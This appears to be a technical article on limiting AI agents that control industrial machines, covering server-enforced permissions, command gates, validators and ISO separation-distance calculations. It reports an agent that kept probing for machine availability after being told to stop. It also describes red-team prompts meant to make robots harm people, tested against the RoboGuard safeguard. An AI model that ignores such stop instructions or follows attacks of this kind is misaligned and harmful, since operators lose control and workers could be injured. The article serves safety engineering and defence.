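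*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), a later document from the Australian agency and international partners, covers agents in general. Its summary advises organisations to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the document recommends human approval where errors would have serious consequences, and quotes its examples: system resets, outgoing network traffic and deleting critical records. These come from office computing, so a plant has to make its own list of machine commands that need approval.

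### Limits in the control server

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates real equipment within fixed limits. The machine makes X-ray mirrors by depositing alternating films of ruthenium and carbon, each a few nanometres thick, in a vacuum chamber. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, writes a recipe of timed steps and submits it to the software that controls the machine.

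The agent has no safety logic of its own. Five mechanisms in the control server limit what it can do:

1. A licence setting determines whether the server accepts agents at all. Without it, the agent server does not start.
2. Each agent needs a digital key for one of three tiers. The lowest tier gives 12 tools for reading information, the middle one adds four for checking, uploading, starting and aborting recipes, and the highest adds direct commands to devices.
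3. A ceiling for the whole installation overrides the keys. If it excludes direct commands, a top-tier key works only as a recipe key.
4. The server checks every incoming command against the tier of its key, and a command above that tier never reaches the hardware.
5. The machine's interlocks apply to the agent as they do to the operator's control panel, so an interlock that stops a person's action also stops the agent's.

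In this study the agent had a recipe key. One episode shows why it matters whether limits are enforced by the server or only written in the agent's instructions. An operator had left the control software in local mode, so the server refused three uploads. The agent was instructed to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether the machine had become available.

The agent could still do useful work within these limits. The first two mirrors had layer pairs about 20 percent too thick, mainly because carbon was building up faster than the laboratory's records indicated. After receiving the measurements, the agent calculated new deposition rates and came within 2.3 percent of the target, then within 0.8 percent. The researchers had set the pass mark at 3 percent beforehand.

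However, the checks had passed the recipe that was 20 percent off. They also let the machine complete a full run after an operator forgot to load the glass, because no sensor detects whether glass is loaded. Before the real runs, the researchers found that the machine's configuration had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped. Recipes that were correct according to the configuration would have opened the wrong valve, and the safety layer could not have detected the error. With a toxic or flammable gas, a mistake like that could injure someone.

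Nobody has deliberately tried to break the five mechanisms. Penkov and colleagues describe them from the documentation and source code, and do not claim the mechanisms would withstand a determined attempt to break them. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. He and his colleagues disclose this and list 16 defects that their work exposed, seven of them in the control software or its setup.

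Penkov and colleagues point to a system that has been through such an attack, described in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In this system, an agent writes code for the lasers and electronics around electrically trapped atoms. A filter first runs each script in a simulation and compares every hardware operation with limits for that device. If the script passes, the filter issues a single-use token for that exact request. Sensitive actions need a token from a person, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

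Wang and colleagues tested the filter with 1,932 scripts, many of them written to get around it. The filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in a control set, so it did not obstruct routine work. It also blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, but disguised code could evade its first check, which looks for forbidden commands in the text. The simulation does not reproduce some features of the devices, so a script can behave differently on the real hardware.

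### A model that proposes but cannot execute

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for process plants, that the language model "never holds execution authority". The design deals with faults such as a blocked pipe or a failing pump, when operators must find a way to keep the plant safe without shutting it down. Conventional controllers keep running the valves and pumps throughout.

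When monitoring software detects a fault, the system gives the model the current readings and the relevant engineering documents. The model proposes an action, such as a lower flow target, in a fixed format. A separate program, the validator, accepts or rejects the proposal. Accepted actions go to the controllers. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a fixed number of failed tries, a fallback designed by engineers takes over.

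The validator can check a proposal symbolically or by simulation. A symbolic check compares the proposal with a description of the plant to establish, for example, whether the named valve exists and whether the plant can move from its present state to the proposed one. This takes almost no time, but it ignores physics. Suppose deposits have reduced a reactor's cooling so much that the cooling valve is already fully open. A lower temperature target would pass the symbolic check even though the reactor can't reach it. A simulation would show the temperature staying too high, so the validator would reject the proposal and the model might suggest feeding in less material. Simulation takes longer, so the model has time for fewer attempts.

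The rule gives the model more influence than its wording suggests, because once the validator accepts a proposal, the plant carries it out without human approval. In practice, the model still chooses what happens, within fixed limits and with a check on every action. People's safety therefore depends on the validator and the fallback. Vyas and colleagues themselves call the validator the most consequential design decision.

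What happens when the agent runs out of tries matters just as much. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version in which a safety system then takes over, but the pseudocode for the paper's own experiment sends the last rejected action to the plant. The plant was simulated, so nobody was at risk, but a reviewer of a real installation should ask to see this part of the program.

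The 2026 tutorial gives no performance figures. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, had to respond to a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing unit. It chose all 15 expected actions when it had a plain-text description of the plant, but only 12 when the description was simulation code. The experiment tested one fault in one simulated unit, so it is weak evidence of how such a system would handle the unfamiliar faults for which plants would want it.

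### What tighter limits cost

Tighter limits make certification easier, because an assessor can read a validator's rules and test each one. People disagree about whether an agent inside such limits is still worth buying. Zhang sees open-ended reasoning as the main attraction, and does not count a system as agent manufacturing if it only translates requests into a fixed set of pre-programmed actions. Zhang sees two possible ways to certify more open-ended agents, neither of which has been worked out yet. Standards could allow statistical evidence of safety, as they have begun to for autonomous vehicles, or the agent could work on top of simpler components that engineers certify in the usual way.

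The trapped-atom filter lets the agent run calibrations with steps fixed in advance, but prevents it from writing programs that react to a reading halfway through. The filter's simulation always reports that the light detector has counted nothing, so when a script's next step depends on a measurement, the simulation follows only one path. The filter cannot check the other paths and rejects such scripts when it recognises them.

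A similar restriction in the packaging cell would let the supervisor set a speed but not add a rule to slow the machine when trays look bent. That rule might prevent jams, so the operator would need to go into the machine less often. Tight limits can therefore make a plant less productive and, in some respects, less safe.

Vyas and colleagues would restrict the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Their model can interpret alarms, drawings and procedures in ways nobody programmed, but it can only choose from a short list of permitted changes. Similarly, the mirror-making agent devised its own correction to the deposition rates but could only submit recipes. This is probably the better approach where people are within reach of the equipment, because it preserves the agent's ability to work out what to do, which is much of its value. Tight enough limits, though, leave the agent too little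 to decide. Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model if existing rules cover the problem, if there are few possible faults, or if the plant must react within milliseconds.

A plant can also widen an agent's authority gradually. The packaging cell's supervisor might spend its first month only recommending speeds, while the operators record which ones they would have rejected. If the record is good, the plant could let it set speeds between 10 and 20 cycles a minute. Even a perfect record would not justify 25, because the light curtain would be too close for that speed.

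## Checking each command against the state of the machine

A speed within the supervisor's limits can still injure someone, depending on the machine state, which is the current values of conditions such as speed, door position and light-curtain status. Suppose an operator or an agent sends the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine's rules allow the command if the light curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold. But if somebody's hand is interrupting a beam, the rules require a speed of zero and forbid the command.

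### Why the wording cannot settle it

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) uses this example to prove that a checker that reads only text must make mistakes. The checker receives the same command twice, and should allow it the first time, when the curtain is clear, and deny it the second, when a beam is interrupted. If it always gives the same answer to the same text, it is wrong once. Answering at random doesn't improve the average. A checker that allows the command with probability q is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and 1 − q when a beam is interrupted, so it averages q + (1 − q) = 1 right answer out of two, whatever q is. A better model can't improve on this, because the text doesn't show whether the curtain is clear.

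Guardrail models, which read text and flag harmful content, have this problem. Taukoor and colleagues gave two of them 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of them. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless under normal conditions.

Some systems don't check commands at all. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a language model that reads and changes values on a working spray-coating machine at an operator's spoken or typed request. Taukoor and colleagues point out that nothing checks the model's commands before they reach the controller, although the developers note that a check could be added.

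### The answerability audit

A model may judge a command wrongly because it reasoned badly or because it lacked the necessary information. Taukoor and colleagues designed an answerability audit to separate these causes. The audit pairs one command with two machine states that require opposite answers, and a model earns credit only if it gets both right.

Their test has 50 cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe, based on 35 commands for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Thirty of the cases form 15 pairs, and in 12 of these pairs the two cases differ in only one value. For example, "Open inlet valve for filling" is acceptable when the tank is 50 percent full and unacceptable at 96 percent. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged every case from the command's text alone, then with the equipment's ranges and rules added, and finally with the machine state as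 well. Each model answered five times, and the researchers counted its most frequent answer.

| Checker | Pairs correct, text only | Pairs correct, with rules | Pairs correct, with rules and state | Single answers correct, text only | Single answers correct, with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 17 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 33 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
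| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 29 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 18 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Plain rule evaluator | not tested | not tested | 15 of 15 | not tested | 50 of 50 |

Without the machine's state, no model could reliably tell the paired cases apart, even with all the rules. Llama and Qwen occasionally succeeded only because their answers to identical text varied randomly. Receiving the state made correct answers possible but did not guarantee them, and Llama still denied 94 percent of cases. The rule evaluator, an ordinary program that applies the rules to the state values, got every pair right.

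The researchers then swapped the two states in each pair, so the correct answers swapped too. Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11, so their answers did follow the values.

Raw accuracy, the share of single answers that are correct, hid most of this. From text alone, Mistral Small, the larger model, denied every command and scored 66 percent, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and scored 34 percent. The 32-point gap exists only because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was 50 percent for both. A buyer who compares products by raw accuracy on mostly dangerous commands could choose a checker that refuses everything, and operators would probably soon find a way around it.

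Rules help even without the machine's state when the danger is in the command itself. Of 35 commands that asked for out-of-range values, Mistral 7B denied 8 without the rules and 32 with them.

The test is small, and the researchers wrote the commands, chose the states and made up all the rules except the filling station's, which come from a real PLC program. They also used the same rules to decide the correct answers, so the rule evaluator's perfect score shows that its inputs were sufficient but is not evidence of safety on a real machine. The state values were complete, current and clearly labelled, and no command ran on equipment. All four models are small and old by late 2026 standards. Newer ones may well use state better, but the proof still applies to any that receive only text.

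### Building a command gate

A command gate is a deterministic check between the agent and the equipment that allows or refuses each command. Taukoor and colleagues recommend translating the request, reading trusted machine state, and checking all applicable rules before allowing or denying the change. Suppose a rush order arrives at the packaging cell and the supervisor wants 18 cycles a minute.

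This request must reach the gate in a fixed format that gives the machine, the setting, the new value and the time of the decision. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) adds how long the decision stays valid and what it assumes, such as "the line is running". The paper's software rejects any request with a field it does not recognise. If it ignored the field, an agent that asked for a slow start as a precaution might get a start at full speed.

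Translation into this format does not filter out dangerous requests. Taukoor and colleagues gave a translator 132 commands that were out of range, included a request to bypass a protection, or included an unverified claim of approval. Without an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, the translator proposed an action for 123 of the commands.

The gate then reads the machine state itself instead of trusting a statement in the command that the door is closed, because the agent may be wrong or someone may have manipulated it. Engineers have to decide how old each value may be. A minute-old tray count is probably fine, but a light-curtain reading of that age is useless. They also have to choose which sensor to trust. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent for an industrial air-drying plant. The agent's rules prioritize dew-point sensors over humidity sensors, which are unreliable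 in the very dry air where the plant mostly operates.

Next come the ranges and interlocks. In the air-drying plant, every command from the agent passes through the same checks in order:

1. Is the setting on the list that the agent may change?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the absolute limits, the largest permitted step, the hourly and cumulative limits, and the waiting time between changes?

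The third check keeps the agent from undoing something an operator has just done. If the command passes, the software writes the value, reads it back to confirm it, and logs the command. It logs refused commands too.

*APEXA* (2026) describes agents at an X-ray research facility. The server that controls the motors runs five similar checks, including limits on speed and on how long a motor may run. The researchers tested the checks on a simulated controller with four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They report a result of 0 out of 200, apparently the number of unsafe motor commands that got through.

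When a command's effects are slow, as when a higher sealing temperature overheats the film ten minutes later, the gate may need to simulate the change before allowing it. The language model should not do this simulation itself. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's predictions with the equations for their laboratory heaters. The model's prediction for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high, although the heater should have warmed by less than one degree in that time.

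Finally, the gate allows the command, refuses it, or defers it by holding it until a missing reading arrives or a person decides. If the door sensor stops responding, the gate should not treat the door as still closed. Taukoor and colleagues limited their models to "allow" or "deny", and when Qwen was given the rules but not the machine's state, it gave no clear verdict in 37 of 50 cases. They recommend that a real interface offer deferral. Stop commands need different treatment, because holding one back could leave the sealing head moving towards someone's hand.

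### When the state changes after the check

A command can pass every check and still be wrong by the time the machine carries it out. Security specialists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in office agents. For example, someone might change a calendar after the agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. In the packaging cell, the supervisor might ask to restart the line just before the operator pauses it to clear a jam. If the gate reads the line state before the pause, it lets the restart through.

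D'Agati and colleagues measured this gap on emulated and physical control equipment. Their gate read a copy of the machine state from a database, and the copy always lagged slightly behind the controller. The check missed pauses that came a few milliseconds after the command in some tests and more than 100 milliseconds after it in others. A faster gate shortens the unprotected interval but can't remove it, because the command still has to travel from the gate to the controller.

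For the conditions it manages itself, the controller can close the gap between checking a condition and acting on it. A PLC can check the line state in the same pass through its program that starts the conveyor. An ordinary interlock does this by starting the conveyor only if the line is still in running mode. Alternatively, the PLC can increment a version number whenever the line state changes. The command includes the number that the gate read, and the PLC rejects the command if the number has since changed.

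These two methods give different results when an operator pauses the line, clears a jam and resumes. The interlock accepts the old command because the line is in running mode again. The version check rejects it because the agent decided on it before the jam. Rejecting the command seems the better default when people have been working on the machine, because they may have left it in a different condition.

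Version numbers can also block valid commands. If changes come at random, the gate refuses a valid command with probability 1 − e^(−λΔ), where λ is the number of changes per second that raise the version and Δ is the time in seconds between the gate's two readings. If Δ is 0.04 seconds and sensors across the cell report 50 changes a second, a single version number for the whole cell would block about 86 percent of valid commands. A version number that covers only the line state, which an operator changes perhaps six times an hour, would block about one in 15,000. For a value that changes constantly, such as pressure, D'Agati and colleagues raise the version only when the condition "below the limit" becomes true or false.

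The controller's check does not cover information kept elsewhere, such as an order in the production system, so it can miss changes to that information. The experiments used software controllers, and D'Agati and colleagues say their results do not certify safety.

### How well such gates have worked

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks the plans of mobile robots. A designer writes general rules such as "do not harm others". A language model that never sees the user's instructions applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes specific prohibitions in a formal language. For example, if a person is standing in the loading bay, the prohibition might be never to drive there. An ordinary program then rejects any plan that breaks a prohibition.

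The researchers tested RoboGuard with prompts meant to make a robot drive into people, knock shelves onto them or block emergency exits. In simulation, the strongest prompts prepared in advance succeeded 92.3 percent of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's map and prohibitions, 5.2 percent succeeded. RoboGuard still allowed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped every attack in a test based on 35 harmful requests.

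The program enforces whatever prohibitions it receives, so the failures came from the language model that writes them. The model sometimes omitted a necessary prohibition, for instance because it failed to classify a hammer as a potential weapon. When the researchers removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent in one set of tests. RoboGuard is therefore only partly deterministic, and failing in about one attack out of 40 is far too often for a safety function.

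Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, set out a way to judge the advice that an AI system gives plant operators. Their evaluator works offline and does not control anything. It turns each piece of advice into a record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the way to recover if the action fails. The record must pass five tests:

- It is complete and fits the description of the plant.
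- Its evidence is valid and current.
- It deals with the actual hazard.
- The AI's level of authority and the plant's procedures permit the action.
- The physical consequences are acceptable.

A record that fails any of these gets no score, so a correct diagnosis can't make up for a forbidden action. For example, an AI might correctly recognise that a reactor is losing cooling but still recommend an adjustment based on a faulty flow meter. Advice to verify, hold or escalate can pass, and in one distillation case escalating is the only acceptable answer. The first release covers two plants and offers a format for checking, but it reports no scores for any model.

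In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built and tested a version of the propose-and-validate design for process plants. Their system tries each proposed response to a known fault in a digital twin, a simulation of the plant, then checks the response against fixed rules.

| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, five faults | 60 of 60 runs succeeded, 33 seconds on average | 51 of 60 runs succeeded, 41 seconds on average |
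| Chemical reactor, three faults | 28 of 30 runs succeeded, 52 seconds on average | 23 of 30 runs succeeded, 43 seconds on average |

In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a needed pump or valve, but it sometimes switched on a main pump that was already failing. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly shut, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, while GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten, usually after about two corrections. The researchers counted every use of the fallback as a failure, so a failed run in the reactor did not necessarily endanger the plant.

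The times would probably be longer on real equipment. In the earlier heater experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz, the model took 34 seconds on average with the physical heaters and 12 with the digital twin. The real heaters kept running while the model revised its answer, so the readings no longer matched the expected values and the model needed more tries.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows how a simulation gate can accept unsafe targets and reject safe ones. A language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. The gate copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits. If the simulated column broke a limit, the gate used the last accepted targets instead.

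Under one disturbance, the model without the gate stopped aiming for the specified purity in six of ten runs and followed the column's drift instead. The gate kept the drift within bounds but did not catch it at the start, because each early step appeared harmless over the next 30 minutes. The gate later blocked the model's attempt to return to the specification. In a separate test, a one-line change to the model's instructions prevented the drift.

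The gate also blocked far too much. Of its 590 interventions, 534 happened because the specified purity was exactly on a safety limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, it rejected the specification itself and ended all 50 runs at the first step. Engineers can avoid this by leaving a margin between the specified purity and the limit.

In the packaging cell, a short list of rules in the PLC should be enough to check the supervisor's speed changes. Simulation is worth the delay for slow changes such as temperature, and RoboGuard's approach suits checking the wheeled robot's choice of destination. None of these checks is designed for arm movements that a VLA model issues many times a second.

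### What a gate cannot catch

A gate enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down. If an operator is shut inside the packaging machine, a restart passes every check unless the gate has a rule about people inside and a source of information on whether anyone is there. D'Agati and colleagues face a similar problem when an agent leaves an important condition out of its request. Their software lets the plant attach mandatory conditions that the agent can't remove, but someone still has to think of those conditions. Misra and colleagues warn that an incomplete plant description produces misleading verdicts.

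Even a gate with complete rules can allow an unsafe command if its sensor values are wrong or missing. If a door switch is stuck in the closed position, the gate applies its rule as if the door were closed, even when it is open. In one of RoboGuard's tests, the robot's map was empty at first, so nothing prohibited the robot from driving towards a person until its sensors had detected one. Comparing two independent sensors catches some of these errors, though an attacker may falsify both.

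D'Agati and colleagues therefore leave force limits, collision protection and certified stops to separate safety-rated equipment. If a bad command passes the gate while someone's hand is under the sealing head, the light curtain's own circuit must still cut the power.

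## Calculating how far away people must be and how fast the machine may move

After the power is cut, the sealing head keeps moving for a fraction of a second and a robot arm needs time to brake, while the worker keeps walking or reaching towards them. Engineers therefore calculate a protective separation distance, the smallest distance between person and machine at which the machine can still stop before contact.

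### Adding up the distance

A robot can share a space with people if it slows down as they approach and stops before they reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The distance it requires is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Symbol | Meaning | Packaging cell |
|---|---|---|
| v_h | Speed at which the person approaches the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| v_r | Speed at which the robot approaches the person | 1.0 m/s |
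| T_r | Reaction time, from the person coming too close until the robot starts to brake | 0.1 s |
| T_s | Stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot stands still | 0.3 s |
| S_s | Braking distance, how far the robot moves while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance, how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor before it responds | 0.30 m, together with Z_d and Z_r |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | included in the 0.30 m |
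| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's measured position | included in the 0.30 m |

The person can walk 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.10 m at full speed before it starts to brake, and another 0.15 m while braking. Adding the allowances of 0.30 m gives an S of 1.19 m.

If the reaction time is 1.1 seconds instead, the person walks 2.24 m and the robot travels 1.10 m before braking, so S is 3.79 m. Each additional second of delay adds 2.6 m to S because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. Few packaging lines have nearly four metres of empty floor around each robot.

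Designers assume a walking pace of 1.6 m/s when nothing measures the person's actual speed. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, does not cover people who run, jump or fall (ISO, 2024). A worker who trips may therefore reach the arm before it stops, even if the designer made no mistake.

Stopping times also change. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a robot that first needs to be at least 1.90 m from people. Later, it reacts 0.06 seconds more slowly, its brakes have lost 40 percent of their effect, and its position measurements are less certain by 0.10 m. The required distance is now 2.86 m, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of the increase. A person standing 2.0 m away would be far enough away by the original calculation but is now 0.86 m too close. The load also affects stopping time, so engineers should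 measure the stopping time with the heaviest object the robot might pick up.

A walking robot's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore bases the required distance from people on the longest stopping time measured, and does not present the result as certified.

### How long models and controllers take

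Yang and colleagues divide the reaction time into sensing, perception, the model's calculation, communication and the motors' response. If the robot relies on a VLA model to notice a person and stop, the safety distance must account for the model's calculation time.

The next table combines different kinds of delay figures. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the two-cycle delay as a design example for the UR10e, a common industrial arm. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) sets a reaction time of 0.15 seconds for the same arm with a camera and radar tracking the person. The figures for one controller cycle and one model decision are typical rates from Yang and colleagues, not figures for a particular product. The language-model figure is the average measured in Vyas and Mercangöz's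 heater experiment, including retries.

| What takes the time | Time | Distance it adds in the packaging cell |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level robot controller, one cycle | 0.001 to 0.01 s | 0.3 to 2.6 cm |
| UR10e controller, two cycles | 0.004 s | 1 cm |
| UR10e with person tracking, whole reaction | 0.15 s | 39 cm |
| Large robot model, one decision | 0.1 to 0.2 s | 26 to 52 cm |
| Language model setting heater power | 34 s | 88 m |

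The row for large robot models probably understates their delay. A robot that makes ten decisions a second may base each one on an image more than a tenth of a second old, just as a factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes many hours to build.

Counting only a fast controller's reaction time can also make the required distance look shorter than it is. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e moving at 5 m/s, before adding the allowances for intrusion and the person's position. The example counts two controller cycles as the whole reaction time and omits the sensor's delay. It also assumes that the arm stops within 0.05 m in 0.1 seconds, but steady braking from 5 m/s in that time takes 0.25 m. Correcting the braking distance alone raises the result to 0.436 m.

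**The calculation needs the longest delay, not the average.** ISO 13855 defines response time as a maximum. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, says that engineers who measure the overall time use the highest of ten measurements. This works for a brake, which behaves much the same way each time, but it is a poor test of a model on a busy computer. If one decision in 100 is badly late, ten measurements will include no late decisions about 90 percent of the time. Yet a model that makes ten decisions a second would make a late one every ten seconds on average.

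Yang and colleagues likewise argue that a supplier's statistic showing that the delay stays under the deadline 99 percent of the time is a useful sign of performance but not a guarantee. They want the developer either to establish a true upper limit on the delay or to show that an independent fallback acts in time when the model misses its deadline.

**A network adds delay that the plant may not control.** If the model runs on a remote server, each 0.1 seconds that images and commands spend on the network adds 0.26 m to the required distance, and a connection that freezes for a second adds 2.6 m. If the connection freezes indefinitely, no distance is large enough unless the robot stops by itself when messages stop arriving. Delays can also grow gradually. Yang and colleagues describe a building where wireless performance declines over six months as other devices join the network, and nobody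 notices the decline unless someone measures it.

**Some robots carry out several planned movements before they use a new image.** Because a large model is slower than the motors' controller, it often sends movements in batches, called action chunks. Each batch must last at least as long as the model needs to prepare the next one, or the robot jerks or stalls. If the model takes 0.1 seconds and the robot carries out 50 movements a second, each batch must contain at least five movements.

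Longer batches delay the robot's response to people. Suppose the same robot works through 50 movements, which takes a second, before it acts on a new image. If a worker steps forward just after the camera takes an image, the next image comes a second later, and the model then needs another 0.1 seconds. The reaction time is therefore 1.1 seconds even if everything else is instantaneous, and the worker must be at least 3.79 m away. With batches of five, the reaction time falls to 0.2 seconds and the distance to 1.45 m.

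The usual solution is to have separate safety sensors and a safety controller stop the robot, so the formula doesn't include the model's delay. But a model that is slow to detect people will keep driving the arm towards them until the safety controller stops it, and each stop interrupts production.

### Fitting the robot's speed to the distance

An engineer can also rearrange the formula to find how fast the robot may move when a person is a given distance away. Parma and colleagues use this version:

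v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h

Here d is the current distance to the nearest person, a is the robot's braking deceleration, and C includes all the allowances. A robot that stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 seconds brakes at 3.33 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the robot in the packaging cell may move at up to 1.0 m/s when the nearest person is 1.19 m away and up to 0.52 m/s when they are 0.80 m away. It must stand still when anyone is within 0.46 m. With a reaction time of 1.1 seconds, it would have to stand still whenever anyone was within 2.06 m.

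A simpler arrangement uses a laser scanner with two zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot runs at normal speed when nobody is in the outer zone, reduces its speed linearly as a person gets closer, and stops when they enter the inner zone. If the boundaries in the packaging cell were 1.19 m and 0.46 m, the robot would move at 0.47 m/s when the person was 0.80 m away, slightly below the permitted 0.52 m/s. The linear reduction would keep the robot within the permitted speed at every distance between the boundaries.

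The rearranged formula is useful before anyone buys equipment. Yang and colleagues imagine a station where the robot needs 1.90 m but the layout allows only 1.5 m. The team can improve the brakes, move the sensors, restrict the shared area or add a barrier. It can also slow the robot, and in this example reducing its speed from 1.0 to about 0.72 m/s would be enough.

These distances can make a robot very unproductive in a busy area. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot moving parts for 15,000 seconds among people whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard speed rule, the robot averaged 15 percent of its planned speed and completed 41 rounds. Another controller, which predicted the closest approach from the person's measured acceleration and let the arm move off its path, completed 994 rounds. But the arm strayed far enough to risk hitting nearby equipment. The prediction also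 assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. A worker who starts to turn away and then lunges for a falling tray would break that assumption, though the controller updates its prediction 500 times a second.

### Checking the formula against the current standards

The separation formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people. ISO has since moved most of that document into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula is now in Annex L of the standard's second part and the contact limits are in Annex M. ISO (2025) labels Annex L normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. Annex M is informative, meaning it is guidance.

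ISO 13855 covers machinery in general and uses different symbols. For a hazard that moves, Pilz gives the 2024 formula as

S = K × T + D_DS + S_M + Z

K is the person's speed, T is the total time from detection to standstill, D_DS is the intrusion distance and Z covers uncertainties. S_M is how far the hazard moves. For the robot in the packaging cell, S_M is 1.0 × 0.4 − (3.33 ÷ 2) × 0.3² = 0.25 m. This equals the 0.10 m before braking plus the 0.15 m during braking, so the total is again 1.19 m.

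The 2024 formula also adds distance for a robot that is still speeding up when the person appears. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², this adds 1 cm for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds but 1.21 m for 1.1 seconds. The 3.79 m does not include this distance, so a slow reaction is even worse if the robot can accelerate in the meantime.

The calculation for a light curtain in front of a fixed machine is shorter, because the hazard does not move towards the person. Hands move faster than bodies, so K is 2.0 m/s. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calculates the intrusion distance in millimetres as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the thickness of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30 mm, the intrusion distance is 128 mm.

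Suppose the sealing head takes 0.15 seconds to stop at 20 cycles a minute. Leaving aside other allowances, the curtain must be 2,000 × 0.15 + 128 = 428 mm from the head. If the supervisor could raise the speed until stopping took 0.25 seconds, the required distance would be 628 mm. Pilz explains that designers may use the walking speed of 1.6 m/s when the result exceeds 500 mm. That reduces the distance to 528 mm, but a curtain installed at 428 mm would still be 100 mm too close.

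ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, although ISO replaced that edition in November 2024. Under ISO's rules, a dated reference means that only that edition applies, and a standard for a specific type of machine overrides a general one. A careful designer can calculate the distance with both editions and use the larger result. ISO 10218-2 excludes driving hazards when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform, so it covers the arms of the wheeled robot in the packaging cell but not the robot's movement across the floor.

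### When contact is permitted

A robot can't stay 1.19 m away from a worker while handing over a tray. The standard allows contact if the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body, an approach called power and force limiting. A force of 10 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that the limits rest largely on a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. Pain usually starts before injury, so the limits are meant to leave a margin. They apply to slow, sustained contact. For contact lasting less than half a second, the limits are twice as high, except on the face, skull and forehead.

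To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh. As it compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up until they move together, and at that moment the force is greatest. The energy that has gone into the spring is ½μv², where v is the speed at impact and μ is the reduced mass:

μ = 1 ÷ (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

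m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds energy F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

The table applies this to a robot with an effective mass of 5.5 kg. The force, mass and stiffness values for the hand and chest are commonly quoted from ISO/TS 15066, and a designer should confirm them in Annex M before using them.

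| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Stiffness | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
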